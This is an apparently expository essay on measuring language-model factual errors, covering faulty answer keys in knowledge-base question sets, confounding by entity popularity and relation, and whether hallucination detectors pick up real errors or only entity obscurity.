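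Selecting hard questions also collects faulty ones. Suppose 5% of the candidate questions have a false key, and a developer discards every question that a strong model answers "correctly". If the model can answer 80% of the sound questions, only 19% of the candidates are sound questions that survive, but all the faulty ones survive too. Their share rises from 5% to

5 / (5 + 19) ≈ 21%

DRBENCHER has a filter of this kind, which removes questions the model behind it can solve. That may be one reason a quarter of its questions were faulty.

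Li's test shows how a false key affects individual questions. If the landmark models all answer correctly, none of them matches the key, and the question is placed in the hardest tier. When Li corrected the false answers he had found in that tier, every one of those questions dropped two tiers, because the landmark with a trillion parameters had answered them correctly. Before the correction, they had seemed too hard for any current model. There were only four or five such questions (the paper gives both numbers), so they can't have changed the tier's results much.

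Similarly, when Li added a country, a year or another detail to clarify ambiguous questions, about 30% of the candidates for the hardest tier became easy enough for tier 5. The interpretation is less certain here, because the extra detail may have helped the models recall the fact as well as identify which entity the question meant.

One large study suggests that faulty entries are not always more common for obscure entities. Andrade, Mille and colleagues (2026), in *Validating DBpedia Triple Sets for Natural Language Generation*, automatically checked about 600,000 DBpedia triples. Many DBpedia relations specify what type of thing the subject and object should be, and a triple fails if an entity has a conflicting type. For example, (Ibn al-Tilmidh, occupation, Baghdad) fails because a city is not an occupation. The failure rate was 16% for a list of 1,000 important topics, 15% for a longer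 list of about 10,000, and 18% for 1,000 random entities.

These rates measure how often types are mismatched, not how often facts are false. A wrong city of birth passes the type check because it is still a city, but (Albert Einstein, academic discipline, physics) fails because DBpedia specifies an academic journal as the subject of that relation. The check also can't detect shared names or outdated entries. Its results are good evidence that mismatched types are about equally common among famous and obscure entities, but they provide little evidence about the other faults.

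Most of the popularity effect in Head-to-Tail must be real rather than a result of faulty keys. If GPT-4's true accuracy were the same for head and tail and 2% of the head keys were faulty, 54% of the tail keys would have to be faulty to produce its scores of 40.3% and 19.0%. That is far more than Li or von Rad and colleagues found for most relations. Faulty keys also can't explain why GPT-4 abstained more often in the tail, because the key has no effect on whether the model abstains.

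The errors recorded for the newest models are more open to doubt. These models answer many more questions about obscure entities correctly, so the same number of faulty answer keys accounts for a larger share of the errors that remain.

### Repairs and what they cost

The obvious fix is to avoid unreliable relations. In a later round of collecting questions, Li used only the kinds of fact that had done best in his checks, and all 18 questions he then checked passed. Von Rad and colleagues dropped country of origin, place of birth and genre because they were ambiguous, and employer and currency for other reasons. Together with their other filters, this removed about 41% of the 100,113 candidate facts. Such filtering makes a test cleaner but changes its mix of relations, so its error rate is no longer comparable with the original's.

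Repairing a question set can also change how popular its entities are. Zhang and colleagues built a replacement for the sets they had criticised. A language model writes each question along with a database query, and their program keeps the question only if the query returns the expected answer. They inspected 300 of the questions and found 96% correct. However, the program starts from Wikipedia's list of vital articles, which cover important topics, so the figure may not hold for obscure entities. The query check also can't detect false entries in Wikidata.

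Using a language model to write the questions avoids clumsy templates but introduces new faults. In PolyFact, about 4% of the English test questions contradicted the stored answer, usually because the model had added a detail. One question mentioned "the 1979 film Darr", which came out in 1993. After von Rad and colleagues repaired these questions and the faulty translations, they had another model review the test again. This second review found serious problems with 484 of the 2,523 test facts, which they removed. The earlier review had compared each translation with the English question, so it could not detect most of these problems. People rechecked 28 of the new flags and confirmed at least 26.

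Automatic rules also discard acceptable triples. Andrade and colleagues labelled 1,243 triples about 50 well-known entities by hand and found about 1,008 acceptable. Their strictest rules selected 501 triples, 98% of them acceptable, but discarded 517 other acceptable ones. Rewriting the definitions of several dozen relations reduced that loss to 275 and let in only two more bad triples. Losing half the acceptable triples may not matter to a test maker with millions to choose from, provided that the rules don't discard some kinds of entity more than others.

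Another easy method is to delete the questions on which strong models' answers differ from the key, but this can become circular. If a test maker deleted every question on which GPT-5's answer differed from the key, GPT-5 would have an error rate of zero on the rest. The test maker would have removed GPT-5's real errors along with the key's errors, and kept any false answers that the two share.

Li's filter, which discarded questions that a smaller landmark model got right and a larger one got wrong, is a milder version. Such questions may well be ambiguous, but the smaller model may also have made a lucky guess, or the larger one may have been wrong. Deleting them makes large models look better and assumes that knowledge grows with model size. The filter also misses questions whose answer key is wrong if no model gives the same wrong answer, which is how the questions Li corrected had got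 into the hardest tier.

Northcutt and colleagues measured how often a model's disagreement with a label points to a real error. They trained models to flag suspicious labels and had five people review each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. On average, the reviewers confirmed 51% of the flags, so deleting all the flagged examples would have removed about as many good labels as bad ones. The examples were mostly images and reviews, and a modern language model with web access may well do better on facts. But it is safer to use disagreement as Northcutt and colleagues did, to decide which examples a person should check.

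A test maker can estimate the error rate more accurately without repairing the whole key by checking a random sample of the replies that the test counted as wrong. If the measured error rate is 8% and 60 out of 100 sampled replies turn out to be true, the corrected rate is about 3.2%. This check misses false replies that match a false key, so the test maker also needs to check a smaller sample of the replies counted as correct.

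Questions written by people need repairs as well. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a revision of SimpleQA that keeps 1,000 of the original 4,326 questions. The researchers removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, resolved conflicts between sources and revised the instructions for the grading model. Duplicates and overrepresented topics account for part of the reduction, so it doesn't show that three quarters of the original answers were wrong. Because the mix of questions changed too, corrected answers don't fully explain the difference between a model's scores on the two versions.

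## Which differences remain when entity, relation and wording are controlled?

The properties of a question set rarely vary independently. Questions about capitals mostly involve well-known places, while questions about birthplaces often involve little-known people. Answer keys are probably worse for obscure entities, and each relation has its own question template.

An average over whatever triples a database supplied can't separate the effects of entity, relation and wording. Suppose a model errs on 10% of questions about popular entities and 50% of those about rare ones, whatever the relation. If popular entities make up 90% of the capital questions and 10% of the birthplace questions, the error rates are 14% for capitals and 46% for birthplaces. A researcher who saw only these two figures would conclude that birthplaces are harder for the model than capitals, although the relation made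 no difference. Adding more questions from the same source would make both figures more precise but wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### How to separate the influences

The simplest method is to stratify, or sort the questions into groups that are alike in the properties that might distort the comparison. For example, a researcher could compare questions about capitals with questions about birthplaces only among subjects with similar page views. Mallen and colleagues stratified by relation, computing the effect of popularity separately for each one.

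Researchers match groups of questions by discarding some until each group has the same number in every band of popularity. If a set has 40 capital questions and 10 birthplace questions about subjects with 1,000 to 2,000 page views, they keep 10 of each.

Balanced sampling extends this to several properties at once. Four yes-or-no properties have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. If the researcher keeps the same number of questions from each combination, none of the four properties predicts any of the others. But the rarest combination limits how many questions the researcher can keep from each of the other 15.

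Regression keeps all the questions and estimates the influences together. One version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bv + r + t

where p is the probability of a wrong answer, a is a constant, v is the logarithm of the subject's page views, r is a number for each relation and t is a number for each template. The coefficient b then describes the effect of popularity among questions with the same relation and template. But regression can't make up for comparisons that the data lack. PopQA has only one template per relation, so a researcher could estimate the sum r + t but would need more templates to tell the two apart.

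Item-response models, which come from educational testing, estimate an ability θ for each test-taker and a difficulty d for each question:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − d)))

Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, fitted this model to the answers of thousands of language models and looked for features of the questions that explain d. They used maths, logic and common-sense questions, not factual ones. Of the leading features they list for the maths problems, a faulty reference answer had by far the largest effect, adding 3.7 to the difficulty. A language model with an even chance on a problem without this fault would be marked right only about 2% of the time on one with it. Only about 1% of the problems had a faulty reference answer, so the figure is uncertain, but it shows that a difficulty estimated from models' scores also reflects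 errors in the reference answers.

This version of the item-response model also assumes that a more able language model is more likely to answer any given question correctly. It therefore can't represent a pair in which one language model does better on popular entities and the other on rare ones.

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of a template-built question set that includes popularity, relation, wording and errors in the answer key together, but several papers use related methods. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) adds a "feasibility" parameter to an item-response model, and low values may point to ambiguous questions. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) relates question wording to hallucination risk, with and without adjusting for the dataset, and finds a higher risk for questions that lack specificity. *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) and *LMD3* (2024) use mixed-effects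 regressions, which treat some differences, such as those between individual questions or subject areas, as random variation.

### When the mix decides the ranking

A stratified comparison produces many error rates. A standardised rate combines them into one, using a fixed mix of questions:

standardised rate = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

where e is the error rate in a stratum and w is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. An ordinary error rate is the same sum, except that its weights come from whatever questions happened to be in the set.

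Take two models tested on popular and rare entities:

| | Popular questions | Rare questions | Set with 80% popular | Set with 20% popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 60% | 16% | 49% |
| Model B | 12% | 45% | 18.6% | 38.4% |

Model A has the lower error rate when 80% of the questions are popular, and Model B when 20% are. They tie at about 68%. Using the same questions for both models makes the comparison fair but doesn't settle which mix to use. If one model were better in every stratum, it would lead with any mix.

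Such reversals happen with real models. *Popular but Wrong* includes questions about who directed a film and who performed a song. In its results, Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters beat the older Qwen2 with 7 billion on films, by 43.7% correct to 40.1%, but lost on songs, by 18.5% to 25.5%. Each set has thousands of questions, so neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The larger model would lead by 39.6% to 37.7% if the two sets were pooled, because 84% of the questions are about films, but the smaller one would lead by 32.8% to 31.1% if films and songs had equal weight.

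No set of weights is neutral, because each answers a different question. Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026), in *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, built a set of 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, divided as in Head-to-Tail into a head, torso and tail with equal shares of the page views. They asked models to write about each entity. Another model split every response into separate claims, usually 25 to 30, and checked them against the entity's Wikipedia page. For rivers, the page supported 74% of GPT-5's claims in the head, 63% in the torso and 50% in the tail. Three reasonable sets of weights give three different totals:

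| Weights | What the total describes | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' sample (8% head, 20% torso, 72% tail) | The rivers in this test | 55% |
| One third each | Roughly, the rivers people look up | 62% |
| Every river with a Wikipedia page counts equally | The rivers Wikipedia covers, nearly all in the tail | about 50% |

A developer who wants to know how often users will read something false needs weights close to those in the second row. Someone who plans to fill gaps in a database with a model's answers needs weights like those in the third row, or ones that favour even more obscure rivers, because fewer than 10% of the rivers in Wikidata have an English Wikipedia page.

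### Do rare entities still draw more errors?

In RiDiC, the share of supported claims in English falls from head to tail entities for all three models and all three classes. For rivers, the share for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters falls from 58% to 25%. GPT-5's drop is smaller but still large, at 24 points.

Part of the drop could come from the evidence, since a short Wikipedia page can't support every true claim about a river. When Braslavski and colleagues added pages from a Wikipedia search, GPT-5's gap between head and tail shrank from 24 points to 13, mostly because the score for famous rivers fell from 74% to 66%. The tail rose only from 50% to 53%. Adding evidence doesn't change which claims are true, but the checking model saw only the five highest-ranked paragraphs, so paragraphs from the added pages may have displaced more useful ones. Using the better score for each tier leaves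 a gap of 21 points, which is probably closer to the real one.

The data in *Popular but Wrong* allow tighter control because each of the three question sets covers a single relation, which rules out differences between relations. *Popular but Wrong* measures a subject's popularity by its number of Wikipedia language editions and correlates this with correct answers, holding fixed the popularity of the right answer and the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both subject and answer. The remaining correlation was 0.09 to 0.32 for films, 0.01 to 0.23 for songs and 0.00 to 0.22 for basketball players' birthplaces, depending on the model. Models still tended to answer correctly more often about popular subjects, but the effect was modest and sometimes close to zero.

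Holding fixed the number of articles that mention a subject together with the answer may remove too much. Models probably make fewer errors about popular subjects largely because more such articles exist, so the controlled comparison measures only what popularity adds in other ways. The result helps to explain the effect of popularity but understates its total size.

The same study also shows that bins can mislead if they are too wide. The researchers sorted questions into bins by the number of articles that mention both the subject and the answer. Within each bin, they compared questions where that number was high relative to the subject's popularity with those where it was low. Accuracy was higher in the "high" half. If the number of articles were constant within a bin, the "high" half would contain the less popular subjects, and its higher accuracy would contradict the positive correlations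 above. Each bin probably covered a range of article counts, so the "high" half also had more articles that mention both the subject and the answer.

The effect of a subject's popularity also depends on the kind of error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that Llama 3's correct answers rose from 5% for the least popular subjects to 52% for the most popular, but errors based on associations with the subject also rose, from 1% to 14%.

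### Do relations still differ?

One way to control for popularity is to ask about several relations of the same people. *A Wikidata-Based Framework to Measure Cross-Lingual Bias in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Iferroudjene, Poggel and colleagues, 2026) does this with WILA-PopQA, a set of questions about 2,079 people who each have Wikipedia articles in at least nine languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, twelve open models scored 0.69 to 0.88 on citizenship, 0.45 to 0.70 on birthplace, and 0.00 to 0.09 on date of birth.

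The people's fame can't explain these gaps, but the grading explains some of them. A wrong city in the right country earned 0.8 points for birthplace, whereas a date with only the year right earned 0.5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.66 on birthplaces in WILA-PopQA, although it answered fewer than 6% of PopQA's birthplace questions correctly. The people in WILA-PopQA are probably better known, but the generous partial credit must also have raised the score.

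The scores for dates are surprisingly low for people this well known. Of the replies in the requested format, about 1% gave the correct full date and 7% got only the year right. Human reviewers checked a sample of the automatic judgments for citizenship and birthplace, but not for dates, so grading errors haven't been ruled out. Exact dates are probably harder than citizenship, which a model can often guess from a name, but the measured size of the gap isn't reliable.

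WILA-PopQA was designed mainly to compare languages. Iferroudjene and colleagues matched people associated with nine languages by their number of Wikipedia editions, in bands of five, which left 231 people per language and removed about five sixths of the candidates. Models still scored lowest on questions in Arabic for every relation. Popularity measured this way can't explain that, but wording might, because each relation has only one template per language. Native speakers translated the templates, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The number of editions is also a weak proxy for how much text about a person was in a model's training data.

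Using invented subjects eliminates popularity as a factor. For *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made up 200 subjects for each of 15 relations, including a company called Dalete Systems and a landmark called Tedoso Hall. They asked four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about these subjects. A model should always decline to answer, so the share of questions it answers is its conditional hallucination rate.

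That rate still varied between relations and was higher for more "linear" ones. A relation is more linear the better a single simple formula can turn the model's internal representation of a subject into approximately its representation of the answer. For example, a landmark's country is a much more linear relation than a company's chief executive. Across the 15 relations, the correlation between linearity and the hallucination rate ranged from 0.58 to 0.84, depending on the model. Controlling for the length of the question and the subject's name didn't remove this correlation.

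Linearity may not be the cause, because Lu and colleagues could not fully separate its effect from that of how easy the answers are to guess. Still, when models answered questions about real subjects, they were *more* accurate on the linear relations. The same kind of fact can therefore produce few errors in a test of famous entities and many in a test of obscure ones, so even the ranking of relations can depend on the mix of entities.

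Stratifying by popularity also fails to make classes comparable if the strata are defined relative to each class. In RiDiC's tail, 63% of GPT-5's claims about cars were supported, compared with 50% of its claims about rivers. But the average car model's Wikipedia page had about 47,000 views in 2024, and the average river's had about 1,500. A car in the tail is therefore likely to be much better known than a river in the tail, so popularity may still explain part of the 13-point difference.

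### What remains of each shortcut

*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a balanced design with 16 combinations. The researchers asked ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare pairs of entities, for example to say which of two rivers is longer. The questions covered ten attributes, including height, population and atomic number. Each pair appeared in both orders and with six wordings. They also asked each model for the numbers themselves, to see whether it knew enough to answer.

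A model could score fairly well on some of these comparisons without knowing the answers, by always picking the more famous entity. The more popular country had the larger population in 68% of the pairs. Among chemical elements, the same strategy would succeed only 24% of the time, because the best-known elements, such as carbon and oxygen, are light.

To separate shortcuts from knowledge, Lehmann and colleagues recorded four things about each question:

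- whether the entity with the larger value was the more popular one
- whether it came first in the question
- whether its name was more closely associated with words such as "longest", which they call co-occurrence
- whether the model's own numbers put the two entities in the right order

The study kept the same number of questions from each of the 16 combinations and calculated a risk ratio for each property. This ratio is the model's accuracy when the property favours the correct answer, divided by its accuracy when it doesn't.

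| Property | Risk ratio |
|---|---|
| Order in the question | up to about 2 |
| Popularity | about 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Co-occurrence | about 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | up to about 1.5 in the largest models |

A ratio of 1.1 to 1.25 means that if a model is right 50% of the time when fame favors the wrong answer, it is right 55% to 62.5% of the time when fame favors the correct one. Fame therefore has a real but fairly small effect. For every model, the order of the two names mattered more than popularity or co-occurrence, and for most of the small and medium-sized models it also mattered more than the model's knowledge.

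These figures come from models that answered immediately. When the researchers let the Qwen3 models reason first, all three shortcuts became negligible in the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions, though order remained decisive in the smallest version. The shortcuts probably matter less for current models that reason before they answer.

Balancing controls only for properties that somebody measured. Lehmann and colleagues therefore calculated an E-value, which is how strongly an unmeasured property would have to be linked to both the shortcut and the correct answers to explain the whole effect:

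E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

where RR is the risk ratio. For a ratio of 1.1, this is about 1.43, so a fairly weak hidden influence could explain the smaller effects of popularity. The result for order is much safer, with an E-value of 3.28 for the model with the largest effect. Since every pair appeared in both orders, no property of the entities could have produced it.

Balancing also removed many of the answers, keeping between 0.4% and 58% depending on the model and attribute. Accuracy on this subset doesn't estimate how often a model is right about ordinary comparisons, because balancing selected questions so that the model's own numbers would be wrong half the time.

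### Do larger models err less?

The strongest models keep their advantage when entities are grouped by class and popularity. In every class and popularity tier of RiDiC, a larger share of English claims was supported for GPT-5 than for Llama 3. The lead was 16 to 24 points for the most popular entities and 20 to 31 for the least popular, so a test with more obscure entities would widen it. GPT-5 is surely far larger than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, though OpenAI hasn't published its size. However, the score doesn't account for what a model leaves out, and GPT-5 wrote shorter responses.

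The claim is much less reliable for models closer in size. In *Popular but Wrong*, Qwen2.5 models score 21.0% correct on films with 7 billion parameters, 46.9% with 14 billion and 43.7% with 32 billion. The pattern for songs is similar. Li's average gain of 16 points per tenfold increase in size would imply a gain of only about 6 points between 14 and 32 billion parameters, and differences in training could easily outweigh that.

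Lehmann and colleagues argue that larger models do better at comparisons because they use their knowledge better, not because they have more of it. Mistral with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but compared entities less accurately. The researchers may have overestimated the accuracy of Llama's numbers, though, because they dropped the questions for which it gave no usable number, which were 11% of the questions on average and 48% for one attribute. If a reply contained several numbers, their program took the one closest to the truth, which favours models that write more.

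Larger models don't seem to guess less. When asked about Lu and colleagues' invented subjects, a Mistral model with 123 billion parameters answered 68% of the time, and one with 24 billion answered 64% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B answered about 67% of the time before it was trained as a chat assistant and 21% of the time afterward. That training changed the rate far more than the fivefold difference in size between the Mistral models did.

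### Is one model more truthful than another?

KGHaluBench draws new questions for each run, so a model may score well just because it got easy ones. Robertson and colleagues correct for this by estimating how difficult the questions are:

difficulty = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(Q − E)))

where Q is the average complexity of the three relations in the question, E is the popularity of the entity on a scale from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply difficulty rises. They multiply a model's accuracy by the difficulty of its questions divided by the average difficulty. If a run is 5% harder than average, a score of 60% becomes 63%. A perfect score on that run would become 105%, so the adjustment can't be exactly right.

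The weights behind Q and E come from the scores of 34 models on 51,000 questions. Using them as evidence that models make more errors on difficult questions would be circular, because difficulty was defined by errors. Using them to compare models is less of a problem, because the same weights apply to all models and each of the 34 contributed only about 3% of the data. But faults in the test also affect the weights, so a relation with many false entries in Wikidata would count as difficult, just like the faulty maths problems.

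The adjustment barely changed the results. The average accuracy of the 25 models went from 45.30% to 45.25%, and the average standard deviation between runs went from 2.57 to 2.45 points. Robertson and colleagues see this as evidence that the adjustment reduces popularity bias and makes the test fairer. A better explanation for the small change is that there was little to correct. All runs sample from Wikidata in the same way, so their mixes differ only by chance, and averaging ten runs removes most of that difference. The adjustment doesn't address whether Wikidata's mix is the right one, and the choice of mix decided the ranking of models A and B.

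Some of the resulting scores are too close to rank the models reliably. GPT-5 scores 65.6%, Grok 4 63.7% and GPT-4.1 63.6%. The spread between runs is about 2.5 points, which makes each ten-run average uncertain by roughly 0.8 points, so a two-point lead could be due to chance.

Other ranks depend on how the test scores abstentions. GPT-5 mini and GPT-4.1 mini have similar adjusted scores, at 49.6% and 48.1%, but GPT-5 mini declined to answer half the questions and GPT-4.1 mini almost none. An abstention earns one of three possible points, so abstentions add about 17 percentage points to GPT-5 mini's score. If abstentions earned nothing, it would score about 33% and fall well behind. GPT-4.1 mini supplied more correct facts, but it also made up answers much more often. About 22% of all its responses failed the check that they described the right entity, compared with about 4% for GPT-5 mini.

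## Do models sense their own errors, or only that an entity is obscure?

Besides checking a model's answers against a key, researchers look inside the model for signs that an answer is false. Some results suggest that models contain information about whether their answers are true. If so, developers could perhaps train models to withhold false answers. But researchers often train and test their detectors on questions made from knowledge bases, where most errors concern obscure entities or hard relations. A detector can then score well by detecting what the question is about, even if it has no information about whether the answer is true.

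### How a detector can succeed without detecting errors

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers for every token, which researchers call activations. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each list has 4,096 numbers. The simplest detector, a linear probe, gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

probability that the answer is false = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

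where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. To find the weights, researchers collect thousands of the model's answers, mark each as right or wrong, and fit the probe to separate the two.

The usual score for a detector is the AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false answer as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

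*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports near-perfect scores of at least 0.997 on HaluEval-QA, a common test set for hallucination detectors. But a simple measure from the first layer alone also scored 0.87 to 0.94. A model is unlikely to have recalled a fact by its first layer, so many of the labels can probably be predicted from surface features of the text.

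In a question set built from a knowledge base, the relation can give the label away. For a detector that only flags answers or lets them pass,

AUROC = (1 + share of false answers flagged − share of true answers flagged) / 2

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about capitals and 1,000 about birthplaces, and a model gets 78.8% of the capitals and 5.7% of the birthplaces right, matching Llama-3.1-8B's rates on PopQA. A detector that flags every birthplace answer as false catches 943 of the 1,155 false answers and wrongly flags 57 of the 845 true ones. Its AUROC is 0.87, although it uses only the type of question and no information about the answer itself.

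Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how much such shortcuts contribute. They trained a classifier to predict whether Llama 3 would answer a question correctly, using only the output of a small language model (22.7 million parameters) that read the question's text and had no access to Llama 3. On questions from ParaRel, the classifier scored 0.826, only slightly below the 0.888 scored by a detector that read Llama 3's own activations.

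They then trained both detectors on 15 relations and tested them on 16 others. The text-only detector's score fell to 0.576 and the activation detector's to 0.703. With a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the drop was similar, from 0.899 to 0.687. Most of what looked like self-knowledge therefore didn't carry over to new relations. Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, because activations might signal real errors differently for each relation. But Seo and colleagues didn't match the subjects by popularity, so the remaining 0.703 may still partly reflect obscurity.

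Faults in the answer key can also train a detector to predict the key's mistakes rather than the model's. ParaRel accepts only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, though he also worked in mathematics and medicine. If many questions about fields of work have incomplete keys like this, a detector learns to flag answers to all such questions, and it scores well because the key marks many correct answers wrong.

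### Three groups of answers

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* separates two kinds of error that most tests of hallucination detectors combine. If asked where Barack Obama was born, a model may answer Chicago, where he has strong ties. If asked the same about Brenda Johnston, about whom it has learned nothing, it may answer Portland simply because Portland is a city. Both answers count as hallucinations, but only the first draws on something the model learned about the person.

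The researchers took 12,293 facts from Wikidata about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. They chose these relations because each has a single answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. They then had Llama 3 (8B) and a Mistral model of similar size complete sentences such as "The name of the father of [subject] is".

To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name, which is the route by which information about the subject reaches the place where the answer forms. They then measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. The average change for correct answers served as the cutoff, which gives three groups:

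- correct answers
- associated errors, which are wrong answers that changed more than the cutoff and so depended heavily on the subject
- unassociated errors, which are wrong answers that changed less

The table shows the size of each group for Llama 3, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views.

| Subjects | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 11% | 60% |
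| Least popular | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Most popular | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Associated errors make up about 1% of all errors on the least popular subjects and 29% on the most popular. The exact shares depend on a somewhat arbitrary cutoff. Because the cutoff is an average, many correct answers must also fall below it, so some "unassociated" errors may depend on the subject as much as those correct answers do.

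The researchers then trained detectors to separate each kind of error from correct answers, using 1,000 examples of each for training and 200 for testing. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3:

| What the detector uses | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations just before the answer | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
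| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row most undermines the claim that models know when they are wrong. Page views contain no information about the model or its answer, yet they identify unassociated errors almost as well as the activations do. A high score on these errors is therefore weak evidence that a detector measures anything beyond an entity's obscurity. On associated errors, page views do no better than chance, and the best detector reaches only 0.69. About 84% of Llama 3's errors were unassociated, so a detector's score on the ordinary mix of errors mostly reflects the unassociated ones, which are easier to detect.

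Some of the gap between the columns arises because the researchers sorted the errors by how much the subject's name influenced the answer. A detector that reads attention to that name was therefore bound to do better on the unassociated errors. The sorting can't explain the page-view result, because the researchers didn't sort by popularity.

They also tried to train Llama 3 to decline questions it would get wrong. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. So when its answers drew on real associations, the model was no more likely to decline the questions it got wrong than the ones it got right. Training on associated errors instead hardly helped, since the model declined only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors.

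### Features for known and unknown entities

If many detectors respond to obscurity, models must represent it somewhere. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found features that represent it in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of content, which makes it easier to interpret than a single activation.

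The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models for several facts about each. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. For each feature they calculated

separation score = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

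and the reverse for features that respond to unknown entities. They then looked for features that scored well on all four types of entity. One feature was active for Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine", and another for "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

These features also influence what the model does. When Ferrando and colleagues artificially strengthened the "unknown" feature, the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, where it had previously declined only some. It also declined a question about a famous basketball player. In one example, strengthening the "known" feature made the model give made-up facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1.

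This is good evidence that models represent whether they know an entity, which is a kind of self-knowledge, but not that they represent whether a particular answer is true. To look for that, Ferrando and colleagues compared an earlier Gemma chat model's right and wrong answers, leaving out questions it declined. The feature that best separated them had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it activates on statements that something is unknown, such as that police have not disclosed a man's condition. The feature may well reflect uncertainty about the answer, but the comparison didn't match entities by popularity, so obscurity could account for part of the score.

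*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) shows that a model can have a clear internal signal of which people are famous while its statements about them are mostly unreliable. Brzezinka asked four Polish models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, to say in one sentence who each of 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes was. A probe separated the famous from the obscure athletes almost perfectly in every model, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. Each model had five attempts per athlete, and there was no famous athlete whom the smallest model described correctly every time. The largest model did so for 19. A more lenient grader, which tolerated small omissions and answers that were cut off, raised these figures to 6 and 33.

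The models also made little use of that signal. Two thirds of their 2,520 answers concerned obscure or invented athletes, but they declined only twice and hedged once. Ferrando and colleagues' results suggest that training a model as a chat assistant can connect the familiarity signal to refusals, but this evidently hadn't happened in the Bielik models. A follow-up on Polish models, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), likewise describes its signal as one of familiarity, not truth.

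### Confidence in wrong answers

A model's confidence is another possible sign of error, and measuring it requires no access to activations. *Popular but Wrong* defines confidence as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. The study uses three question sets, with 10,964 questions about film directors, 2,157 about song performers and 13,309 about basketball players' birthplaces. It measures popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover an entity, and co-occurrence by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both subject and answer.

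The six models were far too confident, averaging 0.765 confidence in their wrong answers. The researchers argue that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones, or more closely associated with the subject, and that models are more confident in such answers.

Their evidence for the first claim is mixed. Depending on the question set, about 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers were more popular than the right answer. But if a model picked its wrong answers at random from the correct answers to other questions, about half would be more popular. The medians tell a clearer story:

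| Questions | Median language editions, right answer | Median language editions, ChatGPT's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Films | 21 | 5 |
| Songs | 31.5 | 39 |
| Basketball players | 75 | 186 |

The wrong cities ChatGPT named for basketball players were much better known than the correct ones, but the wrong film directors it named were less well known. Results from other tests also vary. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models choosing between two scientists hallucinated less often when the wrong one was more famous.

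The second claim has better support, at least for two of the three sets. Among wrong answers about films and songs, confidence rose with the co-occurrence of subject and answer. The correlations, which control for the popularity of the subject and of the answer, ranged across models from 0.18 to 0.50 for films and from 0.14 to 0.66 for songs. For basketball players they were between −0.10 and 0.04, perhaps because so few articles mention both a player and the city. The film and song results fit the three-group study, in which the probability of an answer didn't separate associated errors from correct answers at all.

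The study's confidence measure may contribute to the effect. Seo and colleagues point out that once a model has written "Harry Potter and the", the rest of the title is almost certain, which raises the average confidence even if the title is the wrong answer. The same could happen with well-known names, since "Steven" makes "Spielberg" likely.

*Popular but Wrong* also trains a small program to correct the models' confidence using popularity and co-occurrence. This cuts the average confidence in wrong answers from 0.765 to 0.254. Most of that improvement doesn't need popularity, since a standard method that only rescales confidence, based on how often answers at each level are right, already brings it down to 0.305. Co-occurrence adds a somewhat better separation of right and wrong answers, raising the AUROC from 0.840 to 0.877.

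### Is obscurity a good reason for doubt?

There is a good practical case for letting a detector use obscurity. A person who has never heard of a village should distrust the first population figure that comes to mind, and it is just as sensible for a model to have low confidence in its answers about unfamiliar people. If most errors concern unfamiliar entities, a detector of such entities will catch most errors. Familiarity also depends on the model and not just on Wikipedia, since Ferrando and colleagues sorted entities by what each model could answer.

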